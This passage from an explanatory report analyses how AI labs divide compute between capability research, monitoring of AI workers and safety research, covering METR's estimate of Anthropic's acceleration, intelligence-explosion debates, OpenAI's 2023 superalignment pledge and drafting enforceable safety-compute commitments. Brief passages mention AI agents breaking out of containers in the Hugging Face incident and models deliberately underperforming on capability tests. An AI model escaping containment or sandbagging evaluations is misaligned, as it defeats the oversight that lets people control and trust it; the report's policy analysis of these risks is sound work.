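Slowing the AI workers lets a fixed number of reviewers keep up. The lab could hold a worker's code until someone has reviewed it, or cap the number of long jobs that start each day. It also has to decide whether workers must stop when the monitoring system breaks down. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by thezvi, asks whether people will accept that rule for every system. If monitoring is down 2 percent of the time, workers lose 2 percent of their working time under the rule. Without it, they run unmonitored during those hours. Roon also warns that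 people grow tired of false or minor alerts and stop looking, so asking reviewers to read faster may make them less effective.

### The objection about rivals

A lab that spends 6 percent of its compute on monitoring has less left for research than a rival that has the same chips and does no monitoring. In Gan's model, each percentage point taken from capability research delays the lab by 0.11 months over an 18-month period. If all 6 points came from capability research, the lab would finish about three weeks late, which could matter in a close race. OpenAI also has to pay for monitoring while it expects no profit until at least 2030, as The Next Web notes.

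Rivals did not immediately follow OpenAI's pause. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. But Anthropic was rejecting a pause rather than monitoring itself, so this is weak evidence that a lab's competitors will avoid the compute overhead of monitoring.

One reply is that monitoring is in a lab's own interest. Joshua Saxe, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, argues that no company wants to train models that keep breaking out of their containers and exposing it to security and legal risks. Mowshowitz thinks monitoring alone could have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, OpenAI would have avoided at least part of a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and a longer hold on its largest run. Losing three weeks to monitoring over a year and a half looks reasonable in comparison. But a lab that hasn't had such an incident may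 underestimate the risk, and Mowshowitz argues that labs have long been less careful than even their own interests required.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices spread because companies compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence. Monitoring overhead is also less likely to spread this way than most practices, because outsiders can't see it unless the lab publishes it. Amodei no longer relies on example alone and proposes legislation that includes auditing and limits on speed.

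Common rules would remove most of the disadvantage, but they need a standard that every lab has to meet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says shared safety bars don't exist yet, according to The Next Web. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has argued that pacing should give a lab enough time to meet a safety bar rather than impose a fixed delay. Her reasoning also applies to monitoring. A rule that required every lab to use 20 percent of its compute for monitoring would penalize a lab that had found a way to catch the same misbehavior with less. That lab could use the compute it saved for other work if the rule instead set a minimum catch rate on planted cases and a maximum response time.

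## Estimating how a change in the split alters the speed of AI progress

Anyone who moves compute out of capability research, whether to monitoring, safety research or customers, needs to know how much the move slows AI progress. Dean and Larsen provide two splits, illustrative rather than measured, that make a convenient test case. In one, a lab under no restrictions uses 66 percent of its compute for capability work, including 2 percentage points of customer inference that the lab later trains on. In the other, the lab deliberately slows down and uses 20 percent for capability work, while customers get 51 percent.

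The formula from Redwood Research, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, turns the change into a speed. Capability compute falls to 20 ÷ 66, or 30 percent of its former level. If research labor stays the same, the new speed is

0.303^0.45 = 0.58

If AI workers do all the research and lose chips at the same rate as experiments, it is

0.303^0.55 × 0.303^0.45 = 0.30

Real labs are somewhere in between. If people and AI workers each supply half the labor, the lab keeps 46 percent of its speed. The table shows how other assumptions change the two results.

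| Assumption | Speed if labor is unchanged | Speed if AI workers do all the research |
|---|---|---|
| Central exponents | 58% | 30% |
| Exponent on compute of 0.3 | 70% | 30% |
| Exponent on compute of 0.7 | 43% | 30% |
| Elasticity of substitution of 0.5 | 49% | 30% |
| Elasticity of substitution of 2 | 64% | 30% |
| Labor grows with the square root of the number of AI workers | 58% | 42% |
| Lab protects a final training run that takes 10 points | 46% | 18% |

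The exponents and the elasticity make no difference when both inputs shrink together, so a planner learns more from finding out how much of the research AI workers do than from better estimates of either. The last row also matters in practice, because a lab that insists on finishing its big training run has to take the whole cut from the research that would improve the next one.

### From a slower pace to a later date

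These percentages cover only research on better algorithms and data. Labs also make progress by training each new model with more compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, multiplies training compute by the efficiency gain from better methods to get "effective compute", so the growth rates of the two add. If half of progress comes from better methods and training compute keeps growing as before, a lab whose research runs at 58 percent of its earlier speed still progresses at 79 percent overall. At 30 percent research speed, it progresses at 65 percent. The deep cut in the example would probably shrink the training runs as well, so these figures likely overstate how fast the lab would progress.

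Growth in a lab's computing power limits how long a cut can delay its progress. Kwa writes that compute is currently tripling every year. At that rate, a lab that cuts capability work from 66 to 20 percent of its compute has as many chips for that work after 13 months as it had before the cut. From then on it can do whatever a lab that made no cut did 13 months earlier, and it starts with better methods, so no capability arrives more than 13 months late. The same effect is why halving the research share in Gan's model delays progress by only about four months.

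The AI Futures Project reportedly estimates that a 15 percent cap on compute use from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar delay if the cap applies to capability work, which would otherwise use 66 percent of the lab's compute. Suppose the explosion would have come 18 months after the cap began, and that compute triples every year. The delay is then about 10 months if research labor doesn't depend on chips, and 14 months if AI workers supply all of it. If the explosion would have come after 12 months instead, the delays are 8 and 13 months.

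Without growth in compute, the 18-month case would give delays of 17 months and just over five years. So a forecast of a one-year delay depends mainly on the assumption that labs will keep adding chips at about the current rate. A lab under a cap might earn more, because it could serve more customers, or it might find investors less willing to pay for chips it can't use for research. Either would change the delay more than a modest revision of the exponents would.

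### Whether scarce compute would stop a software intelligence explosion

These estimates assume that a formula for modest changes also works when AI workers multiply research labor a thousandfold. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems find methods that make them better at finding more methods, so progress accelerates with little or no new hardware. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that experts "disagree wildly" about whether this would happen. Some expect several years of progress in a single year. Others think that new ideas will become too hard to find or that experiments will need chips the labs don't have.

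Epoch AI based its argument about chips on the idea that, when labor and experiments are complements, a fixed amount of compute for experiments limits how much extra labor can speed up research. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution in AI research, so it borrowed economists' estimate of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. With that value, Epoch AI argued, an explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

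Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought quotes this argument and replies to it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. He calculates that if the elasticity is about 0.7, software progress can reach at most roughly six times today's pace, even with unlimited researchers of unlimited ability. The pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find. Other published elasticities give maximums from 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

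Davidson considers any ceiling below ten implausible because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop failing ones early and optimize all of the lab's software. A factory has no equivalent for most of this. He also mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, which is weak evidence because only eight people answered and nobody has seen such a situation. If they are right, a lab could reach Epoch AI's ceiling without any AI worker smarter than its best employee.

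Another reply is that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. When a method becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A skeptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, as Whitfill and Wu assume in their second equation. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow down. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but a milder version is still possible, because labs hired many more researchers during the same decade and might have progressed faster still with more large experiments.

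Davidson also argues that labs would reorganize. Economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI workers might invent such methods in days or weeks. Labs could also try several routes to better AI, and only one of them has to work without large experiments.

His objection about extrapolation is the most relevant to a planner. Economists typically estimate elasticities from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two. The table shows what the CES formula gives when labor grows and compute doesn't, with equal weights on the two inputs.

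| Labor multiplied by | Pace at elasticity 1 | Pace at elasticity 0.83 | Pace at elasticity 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |

The three results differ by only about 2 percent when labor doubles, too little to detect in messy data, but by a factor of nearly 200 when labor grows a millionfold. Data from ordinary firms therefore can't show whether AI research has a low ceiling.

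Davidson thinks the true elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would slow an explosion only in its late stages. "Late" is debatable, because in the middle row of the table a thousandfold increase in labor already produces a threefold gap between the ends of his range. He puts the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10 to 40 percent and calls the numbers very tentative. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold growth in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. Someone with a less demanding definition could accept all his reasoning and give a much higher probability.

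Davidson published these figures in the spring of 2025, when AI workers contributed little to research. By late 2026 there was something to measure.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR saw benchmark scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one, among other things, according to its own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models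 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The published part of the analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analyzed the same benchmarks in other reasonable ways. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added Anthropic's newest internal models, so someone who follows only public releases would see less acceleration.

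METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. AI has improved most easily on tasks with clear answers, and progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It thought other causes had played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Readers can debate the measured acceleration, but they mostly have to take METR's explanation on trust because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on what Anthropic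 removed. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that document.

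The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling plausibly caused by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in its amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

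### What a doubling says about research labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons that because training compute grew at its old rate, better methods had to supply all the extra progress. If methods used to supply between half and two thirds of progress, they now have to arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times, since AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

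The second step accounts for experiment compute. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of that factor of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times. With an exponent of 0.55 on labor, it has to increase 3.5 to 7.4 times. Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models, which is consistent with her estimate, although people are poor judges of their own speedup.

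Kwa estimated the same quantity in July, starting from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or 2.8. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes research 1.8 times as fast, while doubling its speed would take 3.5 times the labor. Merged code is a weak measure of output, however, because developers in an earlier METR experiment wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value lowers Kwa's estimate of the uplift in output to about two.

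A randomized experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Because assignment was random, the gap doesn't come from better researchers choosing better models. But this was a pilot with one task, and it measures the gain from using a newer model instead of an older one, not the gain from using AI instead of no AI. It also measures only the effect of changing the AI labor. To learn how a change in the split affects speed, METR would have to vary the participants' experiment compute as well.

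### Tadepalli's reply

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate while researchers sped up. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) doubts that Anthropic would have kept to that rate, because a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more R&D compute. Tadepalli argues that some of the acceleration METR attributed to AI therefore came from additional compute.

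The argument again uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI multiplies labor by K. Each experiment is then more useful, so if extra compute costs the same per unit as before, the lab does best by multiplying R&D compute by K too. Research then goes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labor accounts for 55 percent of that increase and compute for 45 percent. Dividing the 80 percent that METR credited to AI in the same proportions gives 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for R&D compute, leaving 20 percent for everything else.

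A doubling of speed breaks down into factors of 1.36 from AI, 1.28 from extra R&D compute and 1.15 from other causes, multiplied together. If a regulator had held Anthropic's R&D compute to its earlier trend, the company would have sped up by a factor of about 1.56 instead of 2. This is why Tadepalli thinks the result favors limits on R&D compute.

A lab can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow faster, so METR's confidence about training compute doesn't settle this. METR also didn't expect a significant shortage of experiment compute in the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can keep buying more compute, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument. Interviews with Anthropic's staff lend it some support. One researcher described being held back only by "ideas & compute,"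 and no longer by code.

Tadepalli concedes that the assumption of a constant price is doubtful. A lab gets more research compute by buying chips in a tight market or by taking them from customers and training runs, and both become more expensive the more compute it adds. By Tadepalli's numbers, AI's share climbs back to 80 percent only if the cost of an additional unit rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute, but this figure appears to leave out the 20 percent due to other causes. The claim that AI's share is below half is much easier to overturn, since by the same formula a cost increase of just 15 percent per doubling brings AI's share of the whole acceleration to half.

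Anthropic's spending provides a rough check. By You's figures, it was $433 million in 2023 and reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, which implies that spending grew about fourfold a year until then and nearly fivefold a year afterward. Gan's figures show the share not used for paying customers rising from 62 to 73 percent. Together, these numbers put R&D spending at about 1.45 times its earlier trend, while Tadepalli's argument needs at least 1.74 times. AI would then account for slightly more than half of the acceleration. The figures come from different accounts and measure dollars rather than chips, so they can't settle whether AI's share was above or below half. But they suggest that the extra compute was real and that METR's 80 percent gives it too little weight, if the question is what would have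 happened without that compute.

METR may have been answering a different question. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers so productive, neither increase would have happened without AI, and it is reasonable to credit both to AI. Tadepalli considers this a charitable reading of the report. For somebody dividing a lab's compute, the AI workers already exist and only the chips can change, so they need to know how much compute contributes separately.

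The dispute also affects Cotra's estimate of the labor uplift. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, labor has to rise 5.3-fold if experiment compute stays on trend, but only 2.5-fold if compute rises along with labor.

### Past innovations under a compute cap

All of these estimates treat research as one quantity. Barnett instead studied 36 innovations and asked which ones a limit on compute would have prevented. About half would still have been possible under a cap set at GPT-2's training compute, or under a cap of eight H100s. Nine needed almost no operations. Many of these nine are faster ways to do the same calculation, and developers can verify them in a few steps without training a model, though they may need a lot of hardware. Barnett concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

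However, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that used a significant amount of compute. If that continues to 2028, the median innovation will use around 10^24 operations and the median hardware will be about 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level might slow progress. Barnett's method can understate a cap's effect, because it leaves out failed experiments, or overstate it, because researchers under a cap would economize, run smaller tests and look for different kinds of ideas.

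A count of innovations also doesn't show how much each one contributed or whether anyone would have noticed its value. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to reduce the memory a model needs. Its inventors tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, where memory was not a big concern, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. Under a cap, researchers could still have invented it without discovering how important it was. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain might come from a handful of such changes, and that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. If so, the half of Barnett's list that needed little compute could account for far less than half of the progress.

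Barnett's caps are also far tighter than a limit on a lab's capability share. A 15% limit would have left Anthropic with 180,000 of the roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025. That is enough to run 180 experiments at once on the hardware Barnett projects for the median innovation in 2028. A lab under such a limit could still test almost any single idea on Barnett's list, but it would have to test fewer at a time and wait longer to find out which ones work in a full-size model.

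## Writing a safety-compute commitment that can be kept

A lab that has chosen a safety share can keep it private or promise it in public. A public promise is harder to drop when the lab needs more chips to serve customers, and it may lead rivals to promise something similar. But it has these advantages only if outsiders can tell whether the lab is keeping its promise. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, but worded it so loosely that people still disagree about what the company had committed to.

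### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The goal was to learn within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

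In May 2024, days after Sutskever's and Leike's departures became public, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team of about 25 people. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team had received far less compute than promised. Kahn also reported that researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between the quarterly budget reviews, but that executives routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune.

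Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and then lost his influence. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources agreed the team never got close to 20 percent. One source said nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate that figure.

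In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge. They asked it to describe its steps if the answer was yes, and to give the actual percentage if it was no. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise (BNN Bloomberg, 2024), so he didn't have to give a percentage. He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company rather than one team. Altman repeated this on August 1, when he wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources" for safety efforts throughout the company (quoted by NDTV).

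OpenAI is right that it never promised all of the compute to one team. In 2023 it called Superalignment its main bet but wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute." However, it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which it described in the same announcement as separate from its work on the safety of current models. "Safety efforts" is a much broader category. Altman also left out the words "secured to date," which made the promise sound much larger than it was.

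A change in OpenAI's approach to safety may explain some of the refusals. When Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that safety work should rely heavily on testing models under development. Kahn reads this as a shift away from theoretical work on how to make later models safe. Such a shift could have been a good reason to revise the pledge openly.

According to a summary by Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. This fits Fortune's account. OpenAI's reply to the senators contradicts neither report, because it covers who was supposed to get the compute, not how much the team got.

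### What 20 percent could mean

Suppose a lab's compute triples every year from its 2023 level. If it uses one unit in the first year, it uses 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units over four years. The table shows how much safety research would get under four readings of a pledge like OpenAI's. The third reading assumes that "secured" includes chips on order, and that in 2023 the lab had signed contracts for the second year's growth but not for later growth.

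| Reading | Units over four years | Share of all compute used | Share in year 1 | Share in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 level each year | 0.2 | 0.5% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 20% of the 2023 level each year | 0.8 | 2% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 20% of chips owned or on order in 2023 | 2 | 5% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 20% of each year's compute | 8 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The most generous reading gives safety research 40 times as much compute as the least generous. The second seems the most natural, since chips provide computing power for years, and OpenAI could have used a fifth of the chips it had in July 2023 for alignment for four years. Many people who heard "20 percent" probably assumed the fourth. The gap depends on how fast compute grows. If it only doubles every year, the first two readings come to 1.3 and 5.3 percent of the total.

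OpenAI also set no schedule for providing the compute. One of Kahn's sources thought the company might provide 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the first reading, a lab could provide 1 percent of the 2023 level in each of the first three years and 17 percent in the fourth. That 17 percent would be only 0.6 percent of the lab's compute in the fourth year.

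The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is well below what any of these readings requires in the first year, if the lab spreads the compute evenly. But a lab that gave safety research 2 percent of all its compute for four years would provide 0.8 units, exactly what the second reading requires, so it could keep its promise by the end of the fourth year even though it would seem to be breaking it in the first. OpenAI's four years run until July 2027, so it could still argue that it has kept its word.

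### Settling the terms

OpenAI's promise shrank as a share of its compute because the company fixed the amount in 2023 and then kept growing. A lab can avoid this by promising a share of the compute it uses in each period, counting either all compute or only R&D compute. A share of all compute grows with the customer business, even if there is no more safety research to do. For most labs, a share of R&D compute is better because it keeps safety research in proportion to the work that makes models more capable. If R&D falls from 70 to 50 of a lab's 100 units, a 20 percent promise falls from 14 units to 10, but capability research has less compute too.

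The unit also matters, because a lab could fill a quota of chip-hours with old chips. If these do a third as much work per hour as the rest (an invented ratio), 2 percent of chip-hours provides only about 0.7 percent of the lab's operations. Weighting each chip-hour by the chip's speed solves most of this problem.

A quarter is a sensible period for measuring the commitment. A week is too short to be representative, while a four-year total lets the lab put off its obligation at every budget review. A quarterly minimum would have applied at each review at OpenAI.

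The definition of safety research has to be narrow. The lab in the earlier monitoring example used 6 percent of its compute to monitor AI workers. If it had promised 10 percent for "safety efforts," monitoring would fill more than half of the quota without any research being done. Classifiers that screen customers' requests could fill much of the rest. Both are worthwhile but need a separate budget. The definition also needs a rule for work that improves both safety and capability. The lab could exclude such work, as Anthropic did when it measured its own 6 percent, or count a fixed fraction of it.

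At OpenAI, the executives who refused the team's requests were also responsible for the research that competed with it for chips. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to win such arguments, and the team had nobody to replace him. A commitment shouldn't depend on one person's influence. The head of safety research should be able to assign the promised minimum without anyone's approval and need permission only to exceed it. Any refusal should go to the board in writing.

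A lab also needs a rule for compute that safety researchers can't use yet. If they lose it at the end of each quarter, they have a reason to run pointless jobs, but if they can claim it back at any time, executives can encourage them to keep waiting. The lab can instead lend it out and return the same share of total compute, rather than the same number of chip-hours, within two quarters. For example, if a lab's compute triples every year, 100 units become 173 after two quarters. If safety research had lent out 4 of the original 100, the lab would need to return almost 7 units to restore the 4 percent share, because 4 units would be only 2.3 percent of the new total.

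The senators asked OpenAI for a percentage only if its answer was "no." OpenAI answered "yes," so the question did not require it to give one. A lab should have to publish its safety compute and its total compute each quarter, whether or not it thinks it has kept its promise. It should also have to publish its rule for counting and the number of requests it refused. The next section covers how an auditor could check these figures.

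Finally, OpenAI set no penalty for falling short. The main consequences were bad press and the loss of researchers, which came after most of the damage was done. A lab could promise to make up any shortfall with extra compute, or to delay its next large training run until it has done so.

With numbers chosen only as an illustration, a commitment could read:

> Each calendar quarter, the company will give safety research at least 10 percent of its R&D compute, measured in chip-hours weighted by chip speed. Monitoring and customer safeguards do not count, and work that also improves capabilities counts for half. The head of safety research assigns this compute and may lend out whatever the safety teams cannot use, and the company will return the same share within two quarters. It will publish the amounts, the counting rules and the number of refused requests within 30 days of each quarter's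 end. If it falls short, it will not start another final training run until it has made up the difference.

The last sentence may be too strict. If a delay costs hundreds of millions of dollars, executives will be tempted to avoid it by counting doubtful projects as safety research. The lab would be more likely to apply a milder penalty, such as giving safety research one and a half times the compute it missed. Counting mixed work as half is crude, but at least everybody knows the rule in advance.

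### Other commitments and proposals

Google DeepMind and Meta don't appear to have promised a specific share of compute for safety research. In September 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House safety commitment that focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A company could pass an audit of its internal controls while using very little compute for safety research.

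Anthropic has published a measurement instead of a target. It plans to let outside evaluators track its compute allocation, and expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate to deliberately delay the arrival of AI systems of a given capability. OpenAI promised a number in 2023 without saying how anyone would measure it. Anthropic's approach would let people notice if its safety share fell from 6 to 3 percent, but the company wouldn't be breaking a promise.

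Most of the specific numbers come from people outside the labs.

| Source | Minimum for safety | Measured against | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Over four years |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | One third | AI R&D budget | No condition |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 5%, rising to about 25% | All compute | Once a government requires it |
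| ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* | 25%, rising later | Compute | When models reach a set capability score |

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI R&D budgets to go to safety. A budget includes salaries, so a lab can spend a third of it on safety without giving safety a third of its compute. Suppose a lab spends $70 of every $100 of its R&D budget on compute and $30 on staff. If half of the staff spending goes to safety researchers, that covers $15 of the $33 target, and the lab needs another $18 of safety compute, or 26 percent of its R&D compute. A budget target lets the lab decide whether its safety work needs more people or more chips, but the lab can also meet much of the target by reclassifying staff.

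The AI Futures Project proposes two minimums that the US government would enforce, for example 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. That would leave 5 percent for everything else, including capability research. Safety research would get five sixths of the 30 percent that customers don't use. The customer minimum makes this much more drastic than a promise of 25 percent for safety alone, which a lab could keep by taking chips from customers instead of from capability research.

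The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough that little harm would result even if a lab used it all for capability research. The government would raise the minimum if the rules produced useful safety results without advancing capabilities much. The AI Futures Project calls its ideas tentative and suggests that companies and the government try a minimum of 5 to 20 percent now, because the details need testing.

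A LessWrong user called ptd proposes that labs promise to devote 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with further increases after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task would score about 210, so labs would reach the 25 percent share only shortly before such AI arrives. ptd concedes that the demand looks like "a bad joke" compared with plans that limit research to less than 20 percent of compute, but thinks labs might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

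The reasons for the two numbers are weak. The 25 percent is the midpoint of the 20 to 30 percent of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety, which has no obvious connection to what AI safety research needs. To choose the threshold, ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points. A rise of 36 points, from Astra to 205, would then multiply the damage from the worst AI attack so far, estimated at $3 billion to $6 billion, by about 150. The result is $440 billion to $880 billion, close to the $700 billion that ptd gives for Chernobyl. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified.

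A capability trigger is still useful because labs can agree to it before they have to give anything up, but it must be written as carefully as a percentage commitment. A lab could train a model above 205 and use it internally for months before anyone outside tested it. The AI Futures Project also warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests that lead to tighter limits. A trigger should therefore apply to internal models and take effect some points early, since a lab can't create a large safety program overnight.

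### Promising time instead of compute

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive argued that labs had to slow the improvement of their models because AI was increasingly building its own successors (Amodei, 2026). He also feared that a more capable version of the agents in the Hugging Face incident could cause enormous damage within 6 to 12 months. He argued that even one or two extra years for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside each company with access similar to an employee's, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including China's. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

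His second essay, in November, outlines legislation. One of its five principles is a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei still rejects a complete stop. He also announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). He said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

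Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that if a lab kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These are median results from the AI Futures Project's own model, with wide uncertainty.

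The training delay achieves so little in this model partly because the rest of R&D continues. The delay also frees a large block of chips. If the lab uses them for capability experiments, it may recover some of the lost time. Using them for six weeks of safety research, however, could be valuable. A promise to delay training should therefore specify how the lab will use the freed chips.

Time limits, like compute shares, can be hard to check. Someone has to decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable, and a lab could use the model early on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland therefore argues that even a waiting period requires audited reports of compute use.

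Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doesn't want companies to police themselves. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for slowing down. Even a sincere executive in that position has an interest in rules that favor the leader. The same worry applies to a voluntary safety share, since the company chooses its size and definition. This is a good reason to involve outsiders in drafting the commitment and to treat it as a trial for rules that later apply to everyone.

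### The case against fixed shares

A fixed share can waste a lot of compute. At Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion a year, 25 percent would be about $10 billion, compared with roughly $1.6 billion at its apparent current share of 4 percent. If alignment research is mainly short of people, much of the increase would go to weak projects. This is a strong argument against jumping straight to 25 percent, but a much weaker one against a minimum that starts near the current level and rises on a published schedule, which gives the lab time to hire people and build better tests. Lending rules reduce the waste further. Gan's model also suggests that committing early to a constant share has little downside, unless safety research advances capabilities.

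That exception creates a relabeling problem. The larger the minimum, the more a lab gains by calling capability research safety research. Westover and Sheffield point out that labs could not evade a definition that counted everything an AI company does as capability work. But that definition would leave no room for safety research, so they allow narrow exceptions for safety and product development, which regulators could remove if the boundaries proved too hard to judge. They also exempt activities that use little compute.

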